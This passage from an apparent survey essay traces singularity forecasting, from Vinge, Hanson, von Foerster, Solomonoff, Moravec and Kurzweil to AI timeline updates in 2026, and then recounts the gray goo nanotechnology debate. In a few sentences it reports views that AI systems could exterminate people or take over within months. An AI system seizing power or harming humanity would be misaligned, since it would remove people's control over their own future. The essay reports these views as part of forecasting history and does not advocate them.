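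Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would offer clearly safer approaches, but he wrote of his proposals that "about all I am sure of is that they should be considered." One early reader had warned him that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite." Vinge himself worried that amplified people would keep instincts formed over millions of years of deadly competition, whereas a mind built from scratch might be more benign. He added that even an internet that woke up along with everyone using it could seem a nightmare.

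These objections show that amplification is not automatically safe, but not that it is as dangerous as building a new mind. A machine built from scratch would not inherit human aggression, but it would have no sympathy either unless its designers supplied it. Amplification at least starts with people whose motives others know something about, and in Vinge's best case "humans themselves would become their own successors."

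Even that case troubled him. After a few thousand years, a mind that never grew would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person, while one that kept growing would eventually have little in common with the person it had been. If parts of minds could copy and merge with one another, it would also become unclear where one self ended and another began. Vinge concluded that the new era would be too different to judge in traditional terms of good and evil, which he thought assumed separate, unchanging minds that communicate slowly.

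### How it might fail to happen

Vinge also described what people should expect to see if he was wrong. He cited the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, well-known critics of the idea that computers could have minds. He also raised a more measurable doubt, about how much computing power the brain has. Most participants at a 1992 workshop thought that computers would match the brain's raw processing power in ten to forty years. A minority thought that the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than scientists generally believed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

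If hardware power doubled every two years, it would close a thousandfold gap in about 20 years and a gap of ten billion in about 66. Even the larger gap would only delay the singularity, so Vinge's scenario in which it never happened also required hardware growth to stop. He imagined growth leveling off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. People would have some very powerful machines, but none that ever "woke up." The period might look like a golden age, but progress would end.

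By 1998 Vinge considered software the more likely obstacle. In his replies he proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law," under which software's maximum effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same amount to what software could do, so exponential growth in hardware would yield only linear growth in results. Vinge did not present this as a true law, and admitted that he had no measure of effectiveness.

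Vinge offered a way to tell whether the singularity was coming. If programmers kept specifying exactly what large systems should do, he would bet on failure. If they turned to unpredictable, biological methods, the singularity was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be easiest to describe as animals. The test was useful, and the success of neural networks, which learn most of their abilities instead of following such specifications, is evidence that the singularity is coming.

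Vinge (2007) returned to the possibility of failure in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation, which encourages people to think about the next several thousand years. He still considered the singularity the most likely future short of catastrophe, but because it made long-range planning pointless, he assumed for the talk that it would not occur. In his "Age of Failed Dreams" scenario, large software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers stop wanting faster computers that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow down. Moore's law ends without reaching a physical limit, and by 2040 elderly enthusiasts are asking what happened to the singularity.

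He then imagined three long-term futures for a world without superhuman minds. In "A Return to MADness," countries under environmental stress go back to threatening one another with nuclear destruction, and a nuclear war ruins civilization in a single afternoon. In "The Golden Age," the population falls peacefully to about three billion, everyone becomes prosperous, and people live long enough to care personally about coming centuries. In "The Wheel of Time," civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers. He found this future much more plausible than the golden age. He mainly recommended building self-sufficient settlements in space, which first required cutting the cost of reaching orbit, then $5,000 to $10,000 per kilogram, by at least 90 percent.

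In the talk, Vinge did not assume that avoiding the singularity would mean safety. He had also become less gloomy about the machines. According to the summary in the Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), he doubted that they would exterminate people, and thought they would be wise enough to keep humans as a backup that could function without constant connections. When someone asked how long machines might be clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain, he replied, "About four hours." In notes for a 2010 talk, Vinge (2010) kept his forecast and its original dates.

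### Is the future beyond it really unknowable?

Vinge stated his claim about prediction most strongly in a 1995 interview with *Wired* magazine, which Janna Quitney Anderson excerpted in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database. He said he used the word "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point." The economist Robin Hanson thought conversations about the idea wandered too much to test it. As Hanson (1998) recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Good and Drexler were among those who did not. Vinge replied to the comments, and two weeks of open debate followed on an email list for extropians, a group of transhumanists.

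Hanson disputed the comparison behind the claim, that superhuman minds would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. The comparison assumes a single scale of intelligence on which no creature can understand those far above it. Hanson thought that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all. Humans have general language and reasoning, and sciences of the mind, so they should be able to grasp at least the general nature of a more capable mind. One person can hold only so much in mind, but groups already understand and manage things that no member fully understands. Hanson therefore expected the usual uncertainty about the future, not a point beyond which people could foresee nothing.

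Bostrom pointed out that if people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they would have no reason to work toward a good outcome, because they could not tell what effect any action would have. He argued that people could predict some things even about minds they did not fully understand. A superintelligence would have great power to reshape the world to suit its goals, so anyone who knew those goals would know a good deal about the result. He conceded that it might still be hard to work out which arrangement of the world would best satisfy a given goal, or to imagine what living in it would be like.

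Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His best case was that people predict one another using concepts such as a person, a self and a motive, and that these concepts may not apply to minds that can divide, merge and change size. Abstract reasoning does not help much if it starts from the wrong categories. This is a serious problem for predicting how such minds would live or what they would value, but less so for broader predictions, such as that they could not send signals faster than light.

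Vinge had also come to see more merit in Hanson's position over the previous five or ten years. He suggested that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's, and that most of the mind's extra ability might come from something like an extraordinarily good intuition. People already rely on mental processes they are not aware of, so they could imagine such a creature fairly well. Vinge therefore defended a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances, though he still intuitively favored the strong one.

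Hanson had complained that the word "unknowable" discouraged intelligent people from thinking past a certain point, and asked Vinge to rebuke fans who used it that way. Vinge answered that he enjoyed such speculation himself, and that if the transition was gradual, it was "a matter of life and death" for people to speculate, an answer that makes sense only if some of the speculation can be right.

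The milder claim largely settled this part of the dispute. In a follow-up post, *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and argued that their real disagreement was about speed. In his view, most thoughtful people would grant that our descendants a billion years from now might be very hard to imagine, but Vinge expected a change of that size within a few years of the first superhuman machines and had supported this only with his analogy between natural selection, human thought and faster simulation.

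Hanson took the analogy to mean that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking run faster, and he gave two counterexamples. Progress had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and enormous gains in computer speed over the previous century had not increased the rate of progress much. The first example shows that other things, such as better social organization, can speed up progress, but not that faster minds would fail to. The second is harder to interpret because the computers of 1998 did calculations for human researchers and could not take over the research. Neither example rules out the jump Vinge expected, but Vinge's analogy does not establish that the jump would take years rather than centuries.

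## How were dates put on the singularity, and how have they fared?

Vinge and Hanson disagreed about how fast things would change once superhuman machines existed. To predict when such machines will arrive, a forecaster has to assume how fast technology will grow until then. Most have assumed either exponential or hyperbolic growth.

In exponential growth, a quantity N grows at a rate proportional to its size: dN/dt = aN, where a is constant. The solution is N = N₀e^(at), where N₀ is the starting size, and N doubles every 0.693/a years. At 2 percent a year, N doubles about every 35 years, however large it has become. N is finite on every date.

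In the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth, the relative growth rate rises in proportion to N, so dN/dt = aN². If N equals N₀ at time zero, the solution is N = 1/(a(T − t)), with T = 1/(aN₀). As t approaches T, the denominator shrinks to zero and N grows without limit. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 32 years, the next three take 16, 8 and 4, and infinitely many doublings fit into 64 years.

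A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a particular date, which can be taken as the date of the singularity. Anyone who extends an exponential curve has to choose a level that counts as the event, such as the computing power of a human brain, because the curve never reaches infinity in finite time.

### Doomsday on a Friday

The best-known hyperbolic forecast, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", was about human population. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published it in *Science* in November 1960. Population modelers usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster's group argued that because people can communicate and so work together against nature, a larger population would be better at keeping its members alive, and its growth rate would rise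 with its size.

They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly the simple hyperbola above. The typical error was about 7 percent. The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, which was also von Foerster's birthday, and the stated margin was five and a half years either way.

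The article was partly a joke, but its serious purpose was to get governments to hold population steady, which by its estimate required cutting the birth rate by about half. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) explained that the forecast assumed people would avoid nuclear war, cooperate worldwide and find an unlimited supply of food. Under those assumptions, they would be "squeezed to death" instead of starving.

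| Year | Formula | Actual population (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |

On 13 November 2026 about 8.3 billion people were alive.

For more than thirty years, the formula's population forecasts looked too low. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby, a scholar of cybernetics, published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to doomsday, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* But by 1987 it was already growing too slowly to stay ahead. The formula implied a growth rate of about 2.5 percent a year by then, and rising. The real rate had peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s and fallen to about 1.8 percent.

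The physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* blames the failure on the model's neglect of finite resources. This explanation is doubtful, because growth slowed mainly as families chose to have fewer children, not because food ran out. Larger and richer populations no longer used their wealth to raise more children, which removed the feedback behind the curve. The post also shows that the data only loosely constrained the date, since a doomsday around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17, fits reasonably well too. The margin of five and a half years covered errors in the population figures but assumed that the equation was right.

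The formula had fit two thousand years of data well, but the forecast still failed because the cause of the growth changed. The formula's results for the distant past were also a warning, since they put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, as the original paper noted.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

A similar feedback could return if money could buy researchers directly, without anyone having to raise children. Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning, worked out this case for computers. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let c stand for the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines of equal ability, and set it to 1 at the start. R is the rate of spending on such machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Then

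dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac

By the first equation, spending adds artificial researchers, and more of them as computing gets cheaper. By the second, computing gets cheaper faster when there are more researchers. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, so that a community of constant size would halve the cost of computing every four years, as he thought the existing one was doing. Combining the equations gives

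dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The c² makes this growth hyperbolic, so c becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R. If R is 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price would buy the equivalent of the whole human community, c becomes infinite in 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5. Cutting spending by 99 percent increases the wait less than fivefold, so in this model a shortage of money would not delay the result for long.

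To date the singularity, Solomonoff guessed that hardware as powerful as one brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, roughly equal to the computer science community, would then cost $100 billion. If the price kept halving for forty years, it would fall to about $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to what he called the "infinity point" in about 2036.

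He did not believe in the infinity. When one appears in science, he wrote, it usually means the equations are breaking down. He claimed only that the community's capacity would probably grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He compared this to giving mankind relativity, aircraft, lasers, computers and the rest of a century's inventions in a single year.

The weaker part of the forecast is its starting point. The equations apply only once machines can do a computer scientist's work. Solomonoff thought building them probably required a general theory of problem solving, which might take 1 to 50 years. His intervals add up to a date between about 2022 and 2076 for the last milestone. He got 2036 by assuming that the software would be ready when the hardware was cheap enough.

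### Measuring the brain in instructions per second

Moravec, the roboticist who had argued that civilization needs intelligent machines to survive, worked with an exponential curve, so he needed a threshold to set a date. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* he recalled first estimating the brain's power at about a trillion operations per second, by comparing its switching operations with those of computer circuits. This seemed horribly pessimistic, since the computers available to AI researchers performed about a million. But when he wrote up the estimate in 1974, he also charted the price of transistors and found that it was falling a hundredfold every decade.

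Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, later based his estimate on the retina, the part of the nervous system that he thought engineers could best compare with a program. He reasoned that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion, instructions per second. He put the brain at about 100,000 times the size of the retina, so matching it should take about 100 trillion instructions per second.

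This assumes that the rest of the brain works about as efficiently as the retina, and that the vision programs of the time were a fair standard for both. Either assumption could be badly wrong. But if the price of computing falls a hundredfold every decade, an estimate that is 100 times too low makes the forecast only ten years too early.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec used a figure of 10 trillion operations per second and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach it before 2010. Virginia Tech reached it in 2003 with a cluster of 1,100 Apple computers that cost about $5 million. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he used the higher figure and predicted that cheap machines would have the required hardware in the 2020s.

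Grace (2015) checked Moravec's second forecast partway through its period and found that prices were close to his curve. The curve implied a price of about $1 for a billion arithmetic operations per second in 2015, and Grace's own estimate was $3. In 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia began selling a $2,000 graphics card that performs about 100 trillion simple operations per second. Moravec was therefore right about the hardware, by his own estimate of the brain's computing power.

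The hardware did not produce human ability. No machine had a person's general intelligence in 2003, and a single graphics card does not have it now. The leading AI systems of 2026 learned their skills in data centers with many thousands of chips. Moravec estimated the computing needed to run a brain, but he left out the computing needed to find the right program.

### Kurzweil's two dates

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001), the leading advocate of accelerating change, extended the exponential curve from computers to technology as a whole. In a later article, *Reinventing humanity*, he wrote that the rate of progress doubles every ten years, so progress in the twenty-first century would equal about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

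Kurzweil's total depends on a convenient way of adding up the decades. It follows if each whole decade is given the rate reached at its end, since 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) is about 20,000. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 15,000. A larger problem is that progress has no unit. It is unclear what it would mean for "technology" to double in the way that a transistor count or a price per calculation can.

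The article also describes growth as turning explosive beyond the "knee of the curve", but an exponential curve has no knee. Multiplying e^t by a constant only shifts the curve sideways, so it has the same shape everywhere, and the apparent bend moves when the scale of the graph changes. Someone plotting such growth in 1900 would also have seen a knee just ahead.

Kurzweil's dates therefore mark when a curve reaches a threshold. He forecast human-level AI for 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), added a singularity in 2045 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, quotes his claims that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do" and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with the machines. He chose to call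 that increase the singularity, although the curve has no special feature at that point.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who used growth curves to forecast product sales and other trends, objected that nothing in nature stays exponential. Growth that looks exponential is usually the early part of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off at a ceiling. In the standard version, a quantity N grows at a proportional rate of r(1 − N/L), where L is the ceiling and r is the rate if there were no ceiling. When N is 1 percent of L, the rate is only 1 percent lower than in a pure exponential, so even good data from this stage cannot show where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

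Kurzweil answered such objections by arguing that each technology follows an S-curve, but a new one takes over as the old one levels off. Vacuum tubes gave way to transistors, and transistors to integrated circuits, while the price of computing kept falling. This is a fair description of the past, but it works as a forecast only if a successor appears every time. Solomonoff relied on the same sequence of inventions but was franker about this assumption, describing his confidence in technologies not yet discovered as "a faith based on performance of the past".

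Modis was surely right that growth must level off somewhere. But his objection refutes Kurzweil's 2029 forecast only if growth levels off below human ability, and the shape of the curve can't show whether it will. The objection is stronger against Kurzweil's 2045 forecast, which requires a billionfold increase.

### Forecasts since 2025

Vinge gave his range of 2005 to 2030 partly because the writer Charles Platt had complained that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists many such promises, including the economist Herbert Simon's claim in 1965 that machines would do any human work within twenty years. The site collects only forecasts that failed or are still open, so it cannot show how often forecasters were right.

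By contrast, recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts and Todd himself had also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies had been mostly too optimistic, and only slightly, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

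The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, publicly revises its dates. In April 2025 it published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates its own research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. By then, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, already thought 2028 was more likely. His median forecast moved to the end of 2029 that August and to about 2030 in November, according to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to about 75 percent.

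The dates then moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AI that a company would value above all its human programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development substantially. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that AI was already speeding up progress at the AI company Anthropic.

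Lifland and colleagues extrapolated several measures of AI's contribution to research and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on recent data from the same company. Less than three months earlier, the reported speed-up had a chance of less than 4 percent under even the most aggressive version of the group's own model. The group released the update quickly and warned that it might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main result.

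Others have changed their forecasts in the same direction. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that some experts now say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

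Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's evidence covers only AI research. Becoming superhuman at every kind of expert work may also require data from other fields, which faster AI research would not automatically supply. This is a good reason to trust the forecast of a superhuman researcher more than that of AI that beats experts at nearly everything. Unlike the older forecasts, neither extends a trend for decades, and Todd's results suggest that the usual recent mistake has been to expect too little. Arrival in the late 2020s is therefore better supported than any twentieth-century date was when it was proposed, though the recent swings show how weakly the evidence favors one year over the next.

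The table judges each forecast only on the event its author named.

| Author | Year | Event forecast | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot | 1960 | World population becomes infinite | 13 November 2026 | Failed |
| Good | 1962 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1978 | Failed |
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | By 2000 | Failed |
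| Solomonoff | 1985 | Machines with many times the capacity of the computer science community | About 2036 | Open |
| Moravec | 1988 | Brain-level hardware in a $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 | Met in 2003, on his estimate of the brain |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Moravec | 1998 | Brain-level hardware in cheap machines | 2020s | Met, on his estimate of the brain |
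| Kurzweil | 1999 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open; late if the newest forecasts are right |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Billionfold increase in human intelligence | 2045 | Open |
| Lifland and colleagues | 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Open |
| Lifland and colleagues | 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Open |

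## How did self-replicating nanotechnology come to be seen as an extinction risk?

Von Neumann had described a machine that copies itself from loose parts in order to understand the logic of reproduction, and the American engineer Eric Drexler wanted to use such machines in industry. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), written while he was affiliated with MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Drexler proposed building products atom by atom with programmable molecular machines, an idea he later called molecular manufacturing. He expected it to make goods abundant, greatly extend human life and take people into space. In a chapter titled "Engines of Destruction", he warned that it could also kill everything on Earth.

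### Why the machines would copy themselves

Drexler's basic machine was the assembler, a device that positions reactive molecules so that they bond where its program requires. Cells already do something comparable when a ribosome reads genetic instructions and joins amino acids in the specified order to make a protein. Drexler thought engineers could design new proteins as parts for crude machines, and then use those machines to build sturdier ones. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote his caveat that assemblers could not make everything that could exist.

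A single assembler would be useless to a manufacturer. It would need about 1.6 billion years to make a gram of diamond at the rate Drexler used, a million atoms per second. Useful output requires trillions of assemblers working at once, and nobody could afford to build them one by one. Drexler proposed having assemblers build more assemblers. The first would be very expensive to develop, but the rest would cost little more than their materials and energy.

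In a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints, Drexler estimated that a machine able to copy itself would need fewer than 150 million atoms, but he assumed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms per second, it would finish a copy in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If every copy also made copies, the number would double every 1,000 seconds and reach 2³⁶, or about 68.7 billion, after ten hours, compared with 36 copies if only the original machine made them. The 68.7 billion machines would together weigh about a milligram. Drexler calculated that in less than two days the machines would outweigh the Earth, if they had not run out of chemicals long before.

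Self-replicating machines in a tank stop multiplying when people stop supplying them with materials and energy. The catastrophic risk comes from machines that can gather both on their own outdoors.

Drexler also expected nanotechnology and artificial intelligence to accelerate each other. Designing molecular machines would take an enormous amount of engineering, which computers could increasingly do. Assemblers could then build much smaller and faster computers. He suggested that a machine modeled on the brain might run a million times as fast, so automated engineers could soon design better assemblers. This resembles Good's intelligence explosion, except that the gains come partly from better manufacturing. This feedback also meant that people might have little time between the first assembler and very advanced ones. Drexler treated the two technologies as a joint danger, writing that both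 "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth" (quoted in Baum, 2003, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*).

### Accident, weapon and state

Drexler's best-known warning in the book was that a simple laboratory accident could release tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything, out-compete real bacteria, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days." Nanotechnology enthusiasts called this the "gray goo problem", although the machines need not be gray or gooey. The name emphasized that replicators could out-compete all other life without being interesting.

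Drexler also considered replicators as weapons. Devastating the Earth with nuclear bombs would take a large arsenal and rare isotopes, but a single speck of replicators made from common elements might destroy all life. He concluded that replicators, like nuclear war, were a possible cause of human extinction.

Drexler's third danger was political. Even a brutal government needs people to grow its food, run its factories and fill its army, so it has a reason to keep most of them alive. A state with replicating assemblers and advanced AI could do without them, and Drexler feared that it might find it easier to discard its citizens than to control them. This could happen without a runaway process or a mistake. It depends on AI as much as on nanotechnology, since machines would have to replace officials and police as well as factory workers.

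Drexler stressed deliberate abuse more than accidents. Gray goo takes up a few paragraphs of the chapter, and much of the rest concerns what states might do with the technology. In a 1990 afterword, he called runaway accidents a well-recognized problem that was easy to avoid, and said the real problem was controlling abuse. He wanted democracies to develop the technology first, cooperate with one another and prepare defenses. In an open letter that Baum reprinted in 2003, he said he had argued from the beginning that the potential for abuse made it imperative for the United States and its allies to pursue vigorous research.

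Still, gray goo was what people remembered. The scenario is easy to picture, and the doubling arithmetic makes it seem almost inevitable once the first replicator escapes. Drexler had also given readers good reason to take such an accident seriously, writing that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers".

### How fast could gray goo spread?

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler had co-founded to prepare society for such technologies, drafted safety guidelines at a workshop in 1999. The law professor Glenn Harlan Reynolds later discussed them in an article on nanotechnology regulation. The guidelines' main rule was that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers could ensure this by making a replicator depend on an artificial fuel or on instructions broadcast from outside. The guidelines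 also discouraged designs that could evolve, because a harmless replicator might acquire dangerous abilities through copying errors. These precautions could help a company that wanted to avoid an accident, but they were voluntary and would not stop anyone who wanted a weapon.

In April 2000 Bill Joy brought the gray goo scenario to a much larger audience in *Wired* magazine. Within weeks Robert Freitas, who worked for Zyvex, a company that hoped to build assemblers, published the first detailed calculation of the scenario's physical limits. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) used "ecophagy" to mean the eating of the environment. He reasoned that living things would be the main target because they contain both the carbon and the energy that replicators would need, while ordinary rock has little of either.

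Freitas estimated that if the smallest plausible replicator could copy itself in about 100 seconds, and its offspring always had food within reach, they could use up the carbon in the living world in about two hours. That estimate leaves out the time replicators would need to travel. Drifting on the wind from a single place, they would take about a month to cover the globe. An accident would probably begin in one place, but an attacker could shorten the delay by releasing replicators in many.

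The more important limit was heat. Rearranging chemical bonds produces waste heat, which Freitas estimated at about 100 megajoules for every kilogram of new machinery. On his figures, the last doubling would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. If the Earth's surface were 4°C warmer than normal, the planet would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more than it receives from the sun, and at that rate it would take about 20 months to shed the heat. Faster replicators would make the planet hotter and be easier to detect. To finish the last doubling in about 12 days, they would have to heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water.

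Very slow replicators would be hard to detect by their heat. But Freitas estimated that they would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 percent of the world's living matter each year to destroy it faster than it could grow back. At that pace, people would have years to find the machines by sampling soil and water.

These limits make Drexler's "matter of days" implausible for replicators that waste as much energy as Freitas assumed. If they wasted a thousandth as much, which Drexler thought possible in theory, the last doubling could take under 20 minutes without making water boil, though Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this. The limits also restrict only how fast replicators can turn living things into copies of themselves. Living things would still die if the planet came close to boiling, so the heat is mainly useful as a warning.

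Freitas concluded that every scenario he examined appeared to allow early detection, but some left little time to respond. In one, solar-powered replicators multiply in the air until they block the sun, going from blocking 1 percent of its light to blocking all of it in about three and a half hours. He thought more sensitive dust monitors could detect the replicators sooner, and that defensive machines could then sweep them out of the air. Those machines would require the same advanced nanotechnology as the attackers. The defenders' main advantages would be that they could prepare in advance and would not have to spend effort copying themselves.

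Freitas thought a replicator that could eat every kind of living thing was "highly unlikely" to arise by accident alone, because building one would require solving so many engineering problems. Someone would have to work toward it for a long time, or deliberately try to create artificial life. He therefore proposed an immediate international moratorium on experiments with artificial life in nonbiological hardware, infrared satellite surveillance of the Earth's surface, and a long-term research program on defenses.

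On the extropians' email list, Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for bringing "hard numbers" to a debate that had too often been about generalities, but also raised several concerns. Another member replied, in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, that the paper did not show a safe path to nanotechnology even if every detail in it was true. The member argued that countries would probably use molecular manufacturing to mass-produce more familiar weapons, such as aircraft and nuclear bombs, long before anyone could destroy the living world with replicators, so people would first have to survive that arms race. This objection is compatible with Freitas's calculations and returns to the danger that Drexler had stressed.

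### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, thought engineers could never build an assembler, though everyone else in this discussion assumed they eventually could. He had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon and was a leading advocate of government funding for nanotechnology, by which he meant materials and devices that chemists could actually make. He worried that talk of runaway machines would turn the public against the whole field.

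*Scientific American* published articles by both men in September 2001. Drexler's *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology* (2001) predicted that molecular machines would transform manufacturing. Smalley argued that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers", as the Foresight Institute quotes him. His first objection, which he called the problem of fat fingers, was that an assembler would need many fingers to control all the atoms around a reaction, and these fingers, themselves made of atoms, could not all fit in such a small space. His second was that the fingers would be sticky, because an atom bonded to a finger firmly enough to be carried might not come off in the right place.

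Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms need no separate fingers because they are already bonded to their neighbors. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes work without fingers too. He wrote again in July, and in Foresight Institute's *Toward closure* (2003) he said that Smalley had apparently retracted his position. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the April letter that December, with three further letters.

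Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but objected that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water. He argued that a water-based assembler could not make steel, silicon crystals or most of the other materials modern technology depends on. An assembler that worked without water, he said, would need chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries," and he asked Drexler to explain it.

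In his reply, which Baum also reprinted, Drexler described a small factory in which conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in the right place and keep them away from anything else they might react with. It would use no enzymes or roaming machines. Chemists already made diamond, metals and semiconductors without living cells. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers could change the conditions or choose a different product.

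Smalley thought this missed the point. Pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction, he wrote, but rarely the intended one, because that requires all of their atoms to move in a coordinated way. He compared it to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

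Smalley's argument about fingers does not work against the machines Drexler had proposed, and his argument about water is overstated. Chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with almost no water. In Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler said he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusions, but of none willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needed water. The New Atlantis (2004) went further, stating that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology.

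But Drexler still had to show that his machines would work, and Smalley's doubt about the list of reactions was serious. An assembler that made one mistake in every million steps would misplace about a thousand atoms in each billion-atom copy. Drexler replied that choosing molecules carefully could make errors as rare as they are in a computer's switches. He supported this with theoretical analysis, but nobody had built a machine that could test it on a long series of reactions. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, sided with Drexler and expected molecular assembly to be helping fight poverty and disease by the 2020s. As of December 2026, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler.

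Both sides also had motives that had no bearing on whether assemblers are possible. A commentator in *Clash of nanotech titans* (2003) complained that government and business had accepted Smalley's view because it was convenient, without carefully studying which view had more scientific merit. Drexler wanted a coordinated national program, and wrote that failing to develop molecular manufacturing in a competitive world would amount to unilateral disarmament.

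Even if Smalley was right about water, he did not rule out every dangerous replicator. He wrote that a water-based nanobot would be a life-form with many vulnerabilities and limitations. Such a machine probably could not consume the world, but bacteria and viruses have similar limitations and can still kill millions of people. On his argument, the danger of self-replication would come from biotechnology rather than nanotechnology.

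### The British scare and a safer factory

By the time the letters appeared, gray goo had reached the front pages in Britain. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, credits Joy's essay with introducing many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of these groups, the ETC Group, campaigned for a moratorium on nanotechnology. In April 2003 the *Mail on Sunday* reported that Prince Charles feared that gray goo threatened the world. The prince wrote in 2004 that he had never used the term and did not believe that self-replicating robots would devour the planet.

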